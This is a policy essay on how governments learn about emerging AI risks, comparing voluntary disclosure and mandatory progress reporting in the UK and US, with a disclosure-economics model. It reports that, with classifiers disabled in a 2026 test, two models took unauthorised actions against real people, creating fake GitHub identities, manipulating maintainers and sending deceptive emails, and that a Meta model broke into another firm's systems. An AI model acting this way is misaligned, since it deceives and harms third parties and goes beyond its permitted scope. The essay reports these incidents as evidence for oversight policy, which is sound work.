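# Voluntary Disclosure or Mandatory Reporting: How Governments Learn of Emerging AI Risks

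## How governments watch for new AI risks

Governments use horizon scanning, the systematic search for early signs of risks and opportunities, to prepare before either arrives. This is difficult with AI because a small number of companies build the most capable models and know a good deal about them before anyone outside does. Governments therefore depend on what companies and academics choose to tell them. Since 2023, researchers and officials have argued over whether this voluntary disclosure is enough or whether the law should require developers to report their progress. The debate took shape in the UK, around plans the government published in March of that year.

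The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises on economic policy, argued in *AI's potential futures* that foresight lets policymakers step in before a trend becomes difficult or impossible to reverse. It thought that governments had invested too little in foresight.

### Horizon scanning and the tasks next to it

British officials define horizon scanning as a systematic examination of information to identify threats, risks, emerging issues and opportunities "beyond the Parliamentary term". Sir Jon Day gave this definition in a 2013 review, and the Government Office for Science repeats it in *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* (updated in 2025). Scanners look for weak signals, which are small or surprising developments that look like background noise until someone connects them with other information.

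The UK government's *The Futures Toolkit* describes a simple scanning process. Officials recruit a group of people from different backgrounds (ten at most to begin with), agree on sources, store what they find in an organised way, analyse it and write a report. The toolkit's main warning is that scanning too narrowly can miss important changes. More people and more sources solve this problem when the information is published in journals and news reports, but they don't reveal a test result that a company has kept to itself.

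Horizon scanning is easy to confuse with three other government tasks. Suppose AI models are becoming able to find unknown flaws in software. Horizon scanning means noticing this trend while the signs are still faint. Risk assessment estimates how likely and how harmful an identified risk is, and ranks it against others. Compliance monitoring checks whether a particular company has obeyed an existing rule, such as one about safeguards. Incident response begins when somebody has used a model to break into a network. Officials doing these three jobs know roughly what they are looking for, but horizon scanners often don't. This makes it hard for them to specify in advance what information they need, which complicates any attempt to put those needs into law.

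### The British plan of 2023

The UK government's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) proposed that existing regulators apply five broad principles, including safety and fairness, within their own sectors, at first without a new statutory duty. Because AI cuts across those sectors, the government would add seven central functions, with horizon scanning listed separately from cross-sectoral risk assessment. Risk assessment staff would keep a register of AI risks across the whole economy and re-rank the known ones. Horizon-scanning staff would follow emerging trends, "convene industry, frontier researchers, academia and other key stakeholders", and help the risk assessment staff identify new risks. Another function, monitoring and evaluation, would check whether the regulatory framework itself was working and whether it was holding back innovation.

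The plan gave the horizon scanners no power to demand information. They could invite companies to meetings, but each company would decide whether to attend and what to say. Ministers proposed no new legal requirements. They argued that rigid rules could hold back innovation and slow the government's response to later advances, and that they needed stronger evidence before deciding on legislation. Horizon scanning and the other central functions were meant to help supply that evidence. This can work only if companies cooperate, because the plan gave the government no new legal means of obtaining the information.

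The UK government also considered compulsory reporting in the document but did not adopt it. In a case study on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, it called specific regulatory action premature but suggested monitoring the amount of computing power that developers use for training. This, it wrote, "could involve statutory reporting requirements for models over a certain size". It added that the measure might be a less useful guide to who has access to powerful models if development became increasingly open-source, and it asked respondents to its consultation whether measuring computing power could be a useful tool.

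The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research body concerned with data and AI, criticised the timing early. In *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), it pointed out that the first versions of the central functions were more than twelve months away, and urged that small monitoring projects start immediately. The government later built technical capacity in what is now the AI Security Institute. However, MLex reported in *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) that, in the Ada Lovelace Institute's view, this body still relied on voluntary cooperation from companies.

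### What developers know first

A foundation model is an AI model that a developer trains on broad data and people can adapt to many tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4 is the standard example from the time of the white paper. Duolingo built a language-learning product on it, and Khan Academy built a tutoring assistant. An error or a new ability in the underlying model can appear in every product built on it. But regulators mostly look at finished products in use, as the Ada Lovelace Institute observed in *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), so they are poorly placed to see what is happening at the developer.

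Two kinds of information matter most for seeing ahead. The first is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers perform to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The sum is simple:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second that each chip achieves × seconds of training

A thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁴ operations a second will perform roughly 2.6 × 10²³ operations in 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds). Governments are interested in this number because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. The Ada Lovelace Institute cited OpenAI research as evidence of a direct link between compute and a model's potential effects on the world. This slightly overstates the evidence, since the OpenAI study measured how well models predicted text, and linking that to social effects needs further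 argument. The institute also accepted that more efficient training or more specialised models could make compute a poorer guide in future.

The other kind is the capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do. Some evaluations measure ordinary usefulness, and others test for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack or design a weapon. Evaluations give more direct evidence about a model than compute figures, which give a rough idea of what to expect. However, an evaluation covers only the tasks that someone thought to test.

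Developers know a model's training compute and evaluation results before anyone else does. A company that intends to train a large model must first budget for the chips, so it knows the approximate training compute before training starts. It then runs evaluations during and after training, and its staff read the results first. It can also use the model internally, for instance for its own programming, before releasing it or without ever releasing it. A government that waits for the launch learns of all this late. Mulani and Whittlestone, in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* (2023), called the result a "foresight gap", meaning that the British government could not see advances in capability coming and so could not easily prepare for them. They blamed the gap for the hasty, panicked policymaking that followed the launch of ChatGPT.

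They also expected it to widen, for two reasons. First, companies had begun to publish less. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and training method, citing competition and safety. Second, as developers adopt more careful checks before release, the time between building a new capability and announcing it may grow. During that time, a government won't know about the capability unless the company tells it.

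The share of new AI PhDs who went to work in industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% by 2020, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute. The institute described the government as "largely reliant on external expertise from industry" to understand trends in the field. Officials may need help understanding the technical reports they receive, and the people best able to help often work for the companies that write such reports.

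Developers do not know everything important about their models. The UK government noted in its white paper that researchers disagreed about how foundation models work, what they can do and what risks they pose. A developer can report how a model scored on a test and still have little idea what will happen when a hospital or bank starts to use it. The Ada Lovelace Institute expected sectoral regulators to be better informed about this, because the agencies that oversee medical devices and care providers already know the makers of diagnostic tools and how hospitals use them. But developers see a model's capabilities early, and horizon scanning depends on early information.

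### Four channels

A government can learn about a model through public disclosure, early access, incident reports or progress updates. These channels differ mainly in when the information arrives and how much of it officials can check.

Public disclosure is information that a developer publishes for everyone. A common form is the model card, which describes a model's characteristics, training data, intended uses and known limitations. Google and other companies have used them. Anyone can read and compare model cards, but rivals can too, so a developer has a reason to leave out what would help them most. Developers usually publish the card when they release the model, which is late for a government that wants to prepare.

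Early access lets a government body test a model before its public release. In June 2023 the British government announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised early or priority access to their models for research and safety purposes. Such access lets officials examine a model themselves instead of relying on what the company tells them. But Mulani and Whittlestone gave three reasons why access does not replace written reports. First, developers may have results from evaluations that a government has neither the staff nor the expertise to run. Second, using a model does not reveal some facts about it, such as how much compute went into it. Third, officials can test a finished model only after training ends, whereas a developer can send a report while training is still under way.

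Incident reports follow a specified harm or failure. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, companies must notify the authorities of a personal data breach within 72 hours. A scheme for AI could also cover near misses, failures that could have caused serious harm but did not. The Ada Lovelace Institute cited a survey of 51 experts from AI companies, academia and civil society in which 96% agreed that the leading developers should report safety incidents and near misses to the state, though this does not show that they would support a legal requirement. A government learns from incident reports only about dangers that have already appeared, so it would receive none about a model that has become far more capable but has not yet failed in any notable way.

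Progress updates are meant to fill that gap. A developer makes them on a schedule or at set stages, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Mulani and Whittlestone proposed one form, the "training run report", for a voluntary British pilot. The company would send a first version before training began and fuller ones during training, before deployment and after it. Each would give compute figures and evaluation results as they became available. If possible, the company would give a month's notice before training and a month's notice before deployment. Of the four channels, this one gives the earliest warning. Companies would also have to write down their plans while they are still commercially sensitive, and revise them as the plans change.

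### Who decides, and who may read

A developer may share information voluntarily or because the law requires it, and in either case the information may be public or confidential. People who argue about these channels often treat these two distinctions as one.

Disclosure can be voluntary or mandatory, and either kind can be public or confidential. A company that chooses to publish a model card discloses voluntarily and in public. One that lets officials test an unreleased model under a promise of secrecy discloses voluntarily and in confidence. The 72-hour breach notice is mandatory, but it goes to a regulator and the company need not publish it. A law that required developers to publish their model cards would make disclosure both mandatory and public.

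A duty to report in confidence to a small government team largely avoids a common objection to compulsory reporting, that it would hand trade secrets to competitors or dangerous details to criminals. That objection is mostly about publication. The Ada Lovelace Institute made a similar argument. It accepted that some information should not circulate widely, such as the inner workings of a powerful model that fraudsters could exploit, and proposed that the government receive it as a trusted intermediary. Confidential reports can still leak from government offices. Mulani and Whittlestone thought this risk was small if few people could see the unredacted reports, but they expected companies to insist that officials take it seriously.

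Both sides accept that developers see new capabilities first and that a government should have some of that knowledge before release. Apart from the question of publication, they disagree about whether the law should require developers to share it. Mulani and Whittlestone kept their scheme voluntary, partly because they feared that a duty might reduce the amount and quality of what companies passed on. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted Parliament to make time for mandatory transparency requirements. The disagreement is partly about how companies behave, and some evidence on that now exists. One question is whether a developer with commercial reasons to stay quiet will still tell a government what it needs to know, early enough to be useful, if no law requires it. The other is whether such a law would give officials more information than they get now, or only what the company's lawyers thought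 safe to write down.

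## The case for voluntary sharing

People who favour voluntary sharing mostly argue that a government can get useful information sooner, and with less trouble, by asking companies for it than by passing a law. This argument doesn't depend on companies being generous.

The clearest advantage of voluntary sharing is speed, because governments can begin testing without waiting for legislation. The US government made its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The body responsible for them, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI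 National Security Testing*. CAISI still had no permanent legal standing then, nearly two years after the first agreements, because Congress had not passed the bills that would provide it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

Agreements are also easier to change than statutes. NIST says it drafted the newest ones to allow a rapid response to advances in AI. It has already rewritten the two from 2024 to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, so agreements can evidently be changed as easily in response to a new government as to advances in AI.

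The argument for voluntary sharing that best fits horizon scanning is that it can provide information no legislator has thought to require. A law has to describe what companies must hand over, and horizon scanners often can't say in advance what they need. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, so that evaluators can see what the models can do when they don't refuse. OpenAI has promised even more access to four private evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the study, they can see checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training), source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the engineers responsible. Legislators could demand all of this, but they would first have to know it existed and define it.

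Mulani and Whittlestone added that regular sharing would build expertise inside government and working relationships with developers. An official who talks to a company's researchers every few months can ask why a test score jumped, and will have a better idea of what to ask next time. To keep the burden light, their scheme would cover only a limited set of models, and companies would report to one office instead of answering the same request from several. Small firms would mostly have nothing to send. But a law could also spare small firms by setting a high threshold, so this is an argument against badly drafted duties more than against duties in general. Their other worry, that compulsion would make companies less forthcoming, is a prediction about behaviour and needs its own evidence.

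### A pilot for Britain

Mulani and Whittlestone published their proposal the same week the British government announced the early-access pledges of 2023. After interviewing policy researchers, British officials and staff at the leading developers, they suggested a pilot run by the Office for Artificial Intelligence, then the government's AI policy unit.

The Office would ask for reports only on new foundation models above some level of training compute or general capability. The proposal left that level open. For each such model, the developer would write a training run report, which could cover:

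- the intended uses of the model and its scores on benchmarks for those tasks
- every evaluation that the company ran and its result, including tests for harmful tendencies (such as deceptiveness) and for dangerous abilities (such as cyberattack, weapon design, or a model's ability to spread copies of itself)
- the size of the evaluation effort, who took part, and the safeguards in place while it went on
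- the training compute in FLOP and the training time, for instance in hours of chip use
- the number and type of chips, and how the company networked them
- the physical location of the computers and the company that provides them

Officials would learn from the evaluations which risks and opportunities to prepare for, and the compute figures would help them forecast what later models might do. With both, they could also notice when developers were getting the same capability from less compute, a sign that any compute threshold was becoming outdated.

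Suppose a company planned to start training a model on 1 June and release it on 1 December. Officials would ideally have a first report by 1 May, with the planned chips, expected compute and intended uses, but few test results. The company would update the report during training, provide a much fuller version by 1 November, including the tests for dangerous abilities, and update it again after release. Mulani and Whittlestone asked for the month's notice only "if possible", so a company could give less without breaking a rule.

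Early access was meant to complement the report. In the example, officials might not get to try the finished model until November, six months after the first report was due.

The staff would consist of one policy manager and two subject-matter experts, possibly on loan from other organisations. They would turn the reports into advice for standards bodies, regulators, and the government's security and scientific advisers. Outside academics and organisations could comment on that advice. Only a small group of highly trusted staff could open an unredacted report. Officials and companies would agree a protocol for passing information on, similar to the Traffic Light Protocol that the US cybersecurity agency uses to mark how widely a recipient may share something. A data portal might later enforce those rules.

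The authors also worried that the scheme might discourage testing. A company that must report every alarming result has a reason not to run tests. They suggested that the government commit in advance to how it would use the information, and perhaps offer some protection from liability.

These arguments were compatible with legislation. Mulani and Whittlestone proposed a pilot and hoped its findings would eventually inform an overall policy regime. *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* (2023), the response to the white paper from Whittlestone's organisation, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), recommended both the voluntary pilot and groundwork for regulating frontier models. CLTR thought the pilot would give the government the visibility it needed to design good rules. On this view, voluntary sharing comes first because officials don't yet know enough to legislate well.

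The pilot's main strengths are that it would have been cheap and early. But it would have relied heavily on companies' honesty, which the proposal doesn't discuss much. Direct access would have let officials repeat some evaluations, but three people could have done little to confirm the compute figures or find out whether a company had left a test off the list.

### What testing has turned up

Britain went on to test models with the developers' cooperation through its AI Security Institute (AISI). In cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol access to the internet and turned off important classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the models then took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations,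 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub, tried to manipulate people who maintain software there, and sent deceptive emails.

AISI traced the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours and did not count them as separate incidents. The figures can't show how often such behaviour happens, or which model is more prone to it, without the number of attempts each model made. The institute had also removed protections that ordinary users would encounter. Still, the test established that both models could move from a practice target to real ones without being told to. AISI's researchers said they didn't fully understand why.

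This test is good evidence for voluntary sharing. Ordinary customers can't switch off a developer's classifiers, so such a test normally needs the developer's help. It also didn't require anyone to predict fake GitHub accounts and write them into a reporting form. But AISI learned of the behaviour only after the models had begun to target real people, and it is now building network controls and live monitoring to catch it sooner.

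It is much harder to judge what CAISI has learned. NIST says that staff from across government join its evaluations, that some testing can take place in classified settings, and that the agreements support voluntary improvements to products, but it gives no example of an improvement. The 40 evaluations therefore show that developers gave officials access, but not what officials found or whether anyone changed a model as a result.

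### Ninety days or fourteen

In early May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI. Together with OpenAI and Anthropic, CAISI then had agreements with all five companies that Tom's Hardware counted as the major American developers. Meta, which was not one of the five, disclosed that summer that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another company's systems during a safety test that an outside contractor had set up wrongly, Nolan reported.

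The day before the May announcement, news outlets reported that the administration was considering a mandatory review of models before release. Anthropic's Mythos had prompted the idea. In April, Anthropic had given selected partners an early version so that they could strengthen their defences against cyberattack before others could use it. Officials wanted similar time to protect government systems.

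The main dispute was over how early the government should get access to new models. ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* reports that a leaked draft of a presidential order would have given the government access 90 days before public release, while some of the companies wanted 14 days. The draft would also have asked developers to keep the government informed about upcoming models, which is close to a progress update. A group of Republican politicians pushed in the opposite direction from the companies, calling for government approval of potentially dangerous systems.

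*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) found that both the draft and the final order ruled out compulsory licensing, even though some officials had earlier talked of an "FDA for AI", after the American agency that approves medicines. The companies were therefore bargaining over the length of a request they could refuse. The draft was milder than ITPro suggested when it wrote that developers could be "forced" to hand models over.

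Donald Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May with AI executives present. According to Lennett, the White House called off the ceremony after overnight pressure from Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks. Trump himself said he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China, CBS News reported in *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look*. He signed a new version on 2 June. Mondaq's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review Of AI Models* put the review window at 30 days, down from 90.

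Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers may give the government access to a model for "up to" 30 days before they give it to "other trusted partners". Mulani and Whittlestone had wanted at least a month, but under the order a month is the most that officials can expect, and a developer could comply by offering two days. Because trusted partners may receive the model well before the public does, officials could still have more than a month before a general launch. The signed order contains no request for regular updates on models in development, although a developer may ask the government whether such a model would qualify for review.

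TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026) reported that Victoria Espinel, head of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, welcomed the order as "a voluntary and phased approach". She thought it rightly emphasized protecting critical infrastructure and fixing software flaws before anyone exploited them.

### A review that nobody outside can read

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the framework for these reviews, and they roughly met the deadline. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that an official confirmed the framework was final but gave no details. On 4 August, the companies at a White House meeting agreed to the framework. The public has had to rely on leaks to learn what it contains.

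According to Nolan, who pieced together the fullest of these accounts, the framework applies to closed models (those whose developers don't release the underlying files) that are state of the art and pose a national security risk. One person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Officials from several agencies review the model in a high-security setting with detailed access logs, and the company's own staff may face limits on using it during the review. The administration reportedly told companies to send models as close to launch as possible, not early checkpoints.

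That last instruction makes sense for a security check, because officials want to test what people will use. For horizon scanning, it removes most of the advantage, since a training run report would have reached officials before training began.

The framework also seems to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the Chinese companies whose models worry American officials most, release their models this way. A voluntary American scheme was never likely to get early reports from them, and officials can download the models once they are released. But the framework, which was meant to spare small firms a burden, may put smaller American companies that publish open-weight models at a disadvantage. These companies fear that customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models, and only a handful of companies were present when officials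 explained the framework.

Critics object for different reasons. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable federal rules, said that a rulebook known only to technology companies doesn't work. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank generally wary of regulation, called it a "de facto licensing regime". Both objections depend on the secrecy, and the administration could address much of the first objection by publishing the thresholds while keeping the tests classified.

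In September the framework was still confidential and the White House had given no release date, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part, so outsiders cannot count the leading models that were not submitted. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its new Astra model and found the process "productive".

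CAISI had no permanent head and an annual budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, a Spanish version of an Associated Press story from the autumn. It had also been renamed CAISSI, to match the president's preference for "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence". It had stopped publishing its safety reports, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. Two unnamed former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics fear that political appointees could soften or bury findings, while others think the connection might bring the centre more money. A compulsory scheme with the same staff and budget would have many of the same problems, but a voluntary one is more exposed to them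 because no statute sets what officials must do with the information.

### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) described it as a turn towards lighter regulation after the June order, and Trump spoke of "self-policing".

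The accord has four layers, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Each company sets up internal controls to monitor its models during training and use, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and attempts by a model to get into systems it shouldn't. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an outside auditor checks them independently. Finally, a committee of independent board members reviews the auditors' reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find. Information passes from the company's staff to its auditor and then to its board, but none of the four layers includes a report to the government.

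The accord could still help governments indirectly. OpenAI linked its agreements with the four outside evaluators to its commitments under the accord, and said that public reports would follow. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. It will look at alignment (whether a model does what its developer intends) and monitoring (whether staff would notice if it didn't). Apollo Research will test whether models, including some unreleased ones, could secretly work against their developers. If such reports appear promptly, governments could learn more from them than from a model card published in launch week.

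US officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a process for their controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then. It is too early to tell how well these measures work.

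### What a company loses by leaving

On paper, a company that withdraws from these arrangements loses very little. NIST mentions no penalty for ending a testing agreement. The company would lose CAISI's test results and its main point of contact in the government. If it stayed out of the review framework, it would also lose its say in which trusted partners get early access to its model, since the White House offers to choose them jointly with participating developers. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding".

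The informal consequences of declining to take part may be more serious. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026) suggested that taking part could become an industry norm, in which case large customers might start to ask about it. The government can also hurt a company in other ways, as when the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026 after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. That dispute was unrelated to testing, and Anthropic later renegotiated its CAISI agreement anyway, but executives at other companies will have noticed it.

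Companies also face some legal risk under older law. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, opened an investigation into several AI companies after the summer's security breaches, and Baker Botts expects it to compel testimony and documents. A company that claimed to follow the accord while ignoring it might be held liable for deceiving the public, though a company that openly abandoned the accord would not be making a false claim.

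Pressure of this kind works best when officials already know a company has something to show them. Suppose a developer finds that a model it uses only for its own research, and has no plans to release, has become very good at breaking into networks. Under the June order, the early-access period is counted back from a planned release, so for this model it never starts. The developer might still contact CAISI. If it doesn't, officials may not know that the model exists, and none of these arrangements lets them demand the test results.

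## The case for mandatory progress updates

A law requiring progress updates would make developers report even if they planned no release, so it would cover a company that keeps a dangerous model to itself. Only some of the arguments for such a law assume that companies are dishonest.

### What a legal duty would change

Companies are least willing to report when they have something awkward to disclose, so a voluntary scheme is likely to miss the reports officials most need. Meta had no testing agreement with CAISI in May 2026, and it disclosed its model's break-in by choice. A reporting duty would apply to Meta and to newcomers that have never dealt with officials. However, an American law can't easily compel a Chinese developer that does no business in the United States.

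A duty to report would also make reports comparable. Companies that report voluntarily pick their own measures. One might announce that AI writes most of its code, while another announces that its researchers save ten hours a week, and officials couldn't tell which had automated more of its work. A law can make both report the same quantity at the same intervals. Regular intervals matter a lot for horizon scanning, because officials can't identify a trend from figures that a company publishes only when they are flattering.

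In a related proposal, *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) argued that investors lacked useful information about companies' AI. They proposed a standing section on AI in the annual reports that American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator, and a separate item for AI incidents. But they wanted companies to report effects large enough to matter to investors rather than "abstract capabilities". That would suit horizon scanners badly, because they especially want to hear about capabilities that have not yet affected anyone's revenue.

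Mandatory reporting is also more durable than voluntary disclosure. A company's promise lasts only as long as its leaders want to keep it, and a new chief executive or a rival's launch can change that. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a 2026 blueprint for federal law from Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticizes the fact that developers can now revise their safety commitments "at will". Legislators can repeal a statute too, but they have to do it in public and it usually takes a while. Officials can also neglect to enforce it, so a statute doesn't guarantee reporting.

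Requiring every developer to report would also keep candid companies from standing out. Suppose two developers have equally dangerous models and only one admits it. Customers and officials would have evidence against the honest company and none against its rival. Confidential reports would hide the admission from customers, but officials might still restrict the company that made it. Such restrictions can be expensive. The US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, though the article doesn't link the suspension to anything Anthropic had disclosed.

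The remaining argument is that mandatory updates can give governments early notice. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that a developer may need 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train a leading model, while anyone with a copy can run it on a few. He adds that nobody can easily verify that a company has deleted every copy. He is writing about how governments could restrain AI development, and he says that the heavy monitoring he has in mind may be less relevant to systems built on company reports. Still, the same facts are a reason to want notice before training starts, when the project is large and sits in a few data centres, and officials have months to prepare.

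A voluntary scheme could offer early notice and standard forms, and Mulani and Whittlestone's pilot would have had both. But it couldn't stop a company from skipping a report in a quarter when the news was bad.

### Two proposals from 2023

In July 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute sent the British government 18 recommendations on AI. Recommendation 16 was to begin introducing mandatory reporting for developers of foundation models operating in the UK. Under the institute's plan, the Foundation Model Taskforce, the government team that later became AISI, would first work out the requirements with industry and test them on companies that volunteered. Officials would then write the requirements into contracts with developers, which could be signed quickly, and Parliament would eventually make them law.

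One of the institute's suggested requirements was that developers notify the government when they begin a large-scale training run, so that policymakers could prepare for an advance instead of "being caught unaware". Mulani and Whittlestone proposed slightly earlier notice, a month before training. The more important difference is that the institute expected the process to end in a law, while Mulani and Whittlestone left that open.

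The Ada Lovelace Institute also wanted developers to report much more than compute figures and test results, including the findings of their in-house audits and information about their suppliers, and to give access to training data. The institute was concerned about a wide range of harms, including breaches of data protection and equality law, and it observed that regulators struggle to enforce existing law on models when they can't see the data used to build them. One set of reports could therefore serve several regulators, but it would cost more to produce than the information a horizon-scanning team needs.

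The institute objected to limiting the duty to "frontier" models, a term it considered hard to define and likely to change in meaning. It preferred to cover all powerful foundation models that companies made available in the UK through an application or an API, which lets other firms' software use the model. But "powerful" isn't much easier to define than "frontier". The duty to send later reports, as the institute worded it, also might not apply to a model that a company uses only internally, because the company hasn't made it available to anyone. The notice of training would still alert officials to such a model at the outset.

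*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) instead focused on frontier AI. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though being listed as an author did not mean agreeing with every claim. Jess Whittlestone, one of the six lead authors, also co-wrote the proposal for a voluntary pilot that year.

"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. The word "could" matters because nobody knows for certain before training what a model will be able to do, so a duty to report that began only after somebody had confirmed a danger would come too late to give warning. The paper suggested that governments might start with models trained on a very large amount of compute, but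 acknowledged that its definition was not precise enough for a regulation.

Anderljung and colleagues argued that three features make these models hard to regulate:

- dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, and developers may fail to notice them
- developers find it difficult to prevent people from misusing a model once it is in wide use
- models can spread quickly to people who will remove the safeguards

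"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" proposes that governments set safety standards, require registration and reporting so that regulators can see what developers are doing, and make sure companies comply. It calls self-regulation an important first step but considers it unlikely to be enough.

Reporting in this scheme is meant to help regulators work out what to regulate and how. The paper pairs disclosure with whistleblower protections, which makes sense because an employee may know what a company left out of its report. It also discusses licences for frontier models, but a government could require reporting without them. A company that must report still decides for itself whether to train or release a model, whereas one that needs a licence must get permission first.

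### The economics of silence

Economists have a good argument that progress updates should not need a law. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that under certain conditions a company with private information will disclose it voluntarily, because outsiders treat silence as bad news.

Suppose every AI company has tested its model and given it a danger score between 0 (harmless) and 1 (extremely dangerous), with all scores equally likely. Each company wants to look safe, and can reveal its true score or stay silent, but can't fake one. If they all stay silent, outsiders assume that each has the average score of 0.5, so every company below 0.5 would rather publish. Outsiders then realise that the companies still silent all score above 0.5, with an average of 0.75. This gives those between 0.5 and 0.75 a reason to publish, which raises the average of the rest to 0.875,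 and so on. In the end, only a company with the worst possible score has nothing to gain by publishing.

Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) shows that this reasoning fails when outsiders can't tell whether a silent company has anything to report. Dye was writing about managers and investors, but his point also applies to AI. Some AI companies will not have run a particular dangerous-capability test, so a company that ran it and got an alarming result can keep quiet and pass for one of them.

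In a simple example, danger is again spread evenly from 0 to 1, but each company has tested its model only with probability p, and a company that hasn't tested can't prove it. Companies that have tested publish scores below some cut-off, t, and withhold scores above it. A company that scores exactly t is indifferent between publishing and staying silent, so t equals the average danger of all silent companies.

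Two groups are silent. Companies that haven't tested make up a share 1 − p of the total, and their average danger is ½. Companies that are hiding a bad result make up p(1 − t), and their average is halfway between t and 1, or (1 + t)/2. So:

t = [(1 − p) × ½ + p(1 − t) × (1 + t)/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + p(1 − t)]

Multiplying out and simplifying gives

pt² − 2t + 1 = 0

This has two solutions. For any p below 1, one of them is greater than 1 and therefore impossible. The other is

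t = (1 − √(1 − p)) / p

If p is 0.75, then t = (1 − √0.25)/0.75 = 2/3, so companies withhold the most dangerous third of their findings. Out of 100 companies, 25 haven't tested, 50 publish reassuring results, and 25 hide alarming ones. Outsiders see 50 silent companies and can't tell which 25 are hiding results. The average danger of those 50 is also 2/3, because the untested companies average 1/2 and those hiding results average 5/6.

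| Chance that a company has tested (p) | Cut-off (t) | Share of test results withheld | Share of silent companies hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.59 | 41% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 33% | 50% |
| 0.90 | 0.76 | 24% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 9% | 90% |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% | – |

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the danger of AI models on a scale from 0 to 1 or knows how many developers have run any given test in private. But the pattern is informative because even when 99% of companies in this example have tested, they withhold the worst 9% of findings, which are the ones a government looking for serious risks cares about most.

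The example also leaves out some things that affect real companies. Publishing can reveal trade secrets, which gives companies another reason to stay silent. But some companies like to advertise a frightening capability because it impresses customers and investors. A company might also slightly distort the truth instead of saying nothing. So the formula shows that the basic theory can fail even when outsiders are perfectly rational and nobody lies, but it doesn't predict how much developers hide.

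Companies could get around a law that only requires them to report their test results. A company with a bad result could claim that it never ran the test. Even if officials caught every company that did this, others could avoid the duty by not testing.

The law might make companies less keen to test. With p at 0.75 and no law, outsiders judge an untested company's danger to be 2/3. A company that tests can publish a good score and withhold a bad one, so testing lowers its judged danger to 4/9 on average, or about 0.44. If a perfectly enforced law requires every tested company to publish, outsiders know that a silent company hasn't tested and judge its danger to be 1/2. Companies that test must publish even bad scores, so their judged danger also averages 1/2, and they have spent money on testing without looking any safer on average.

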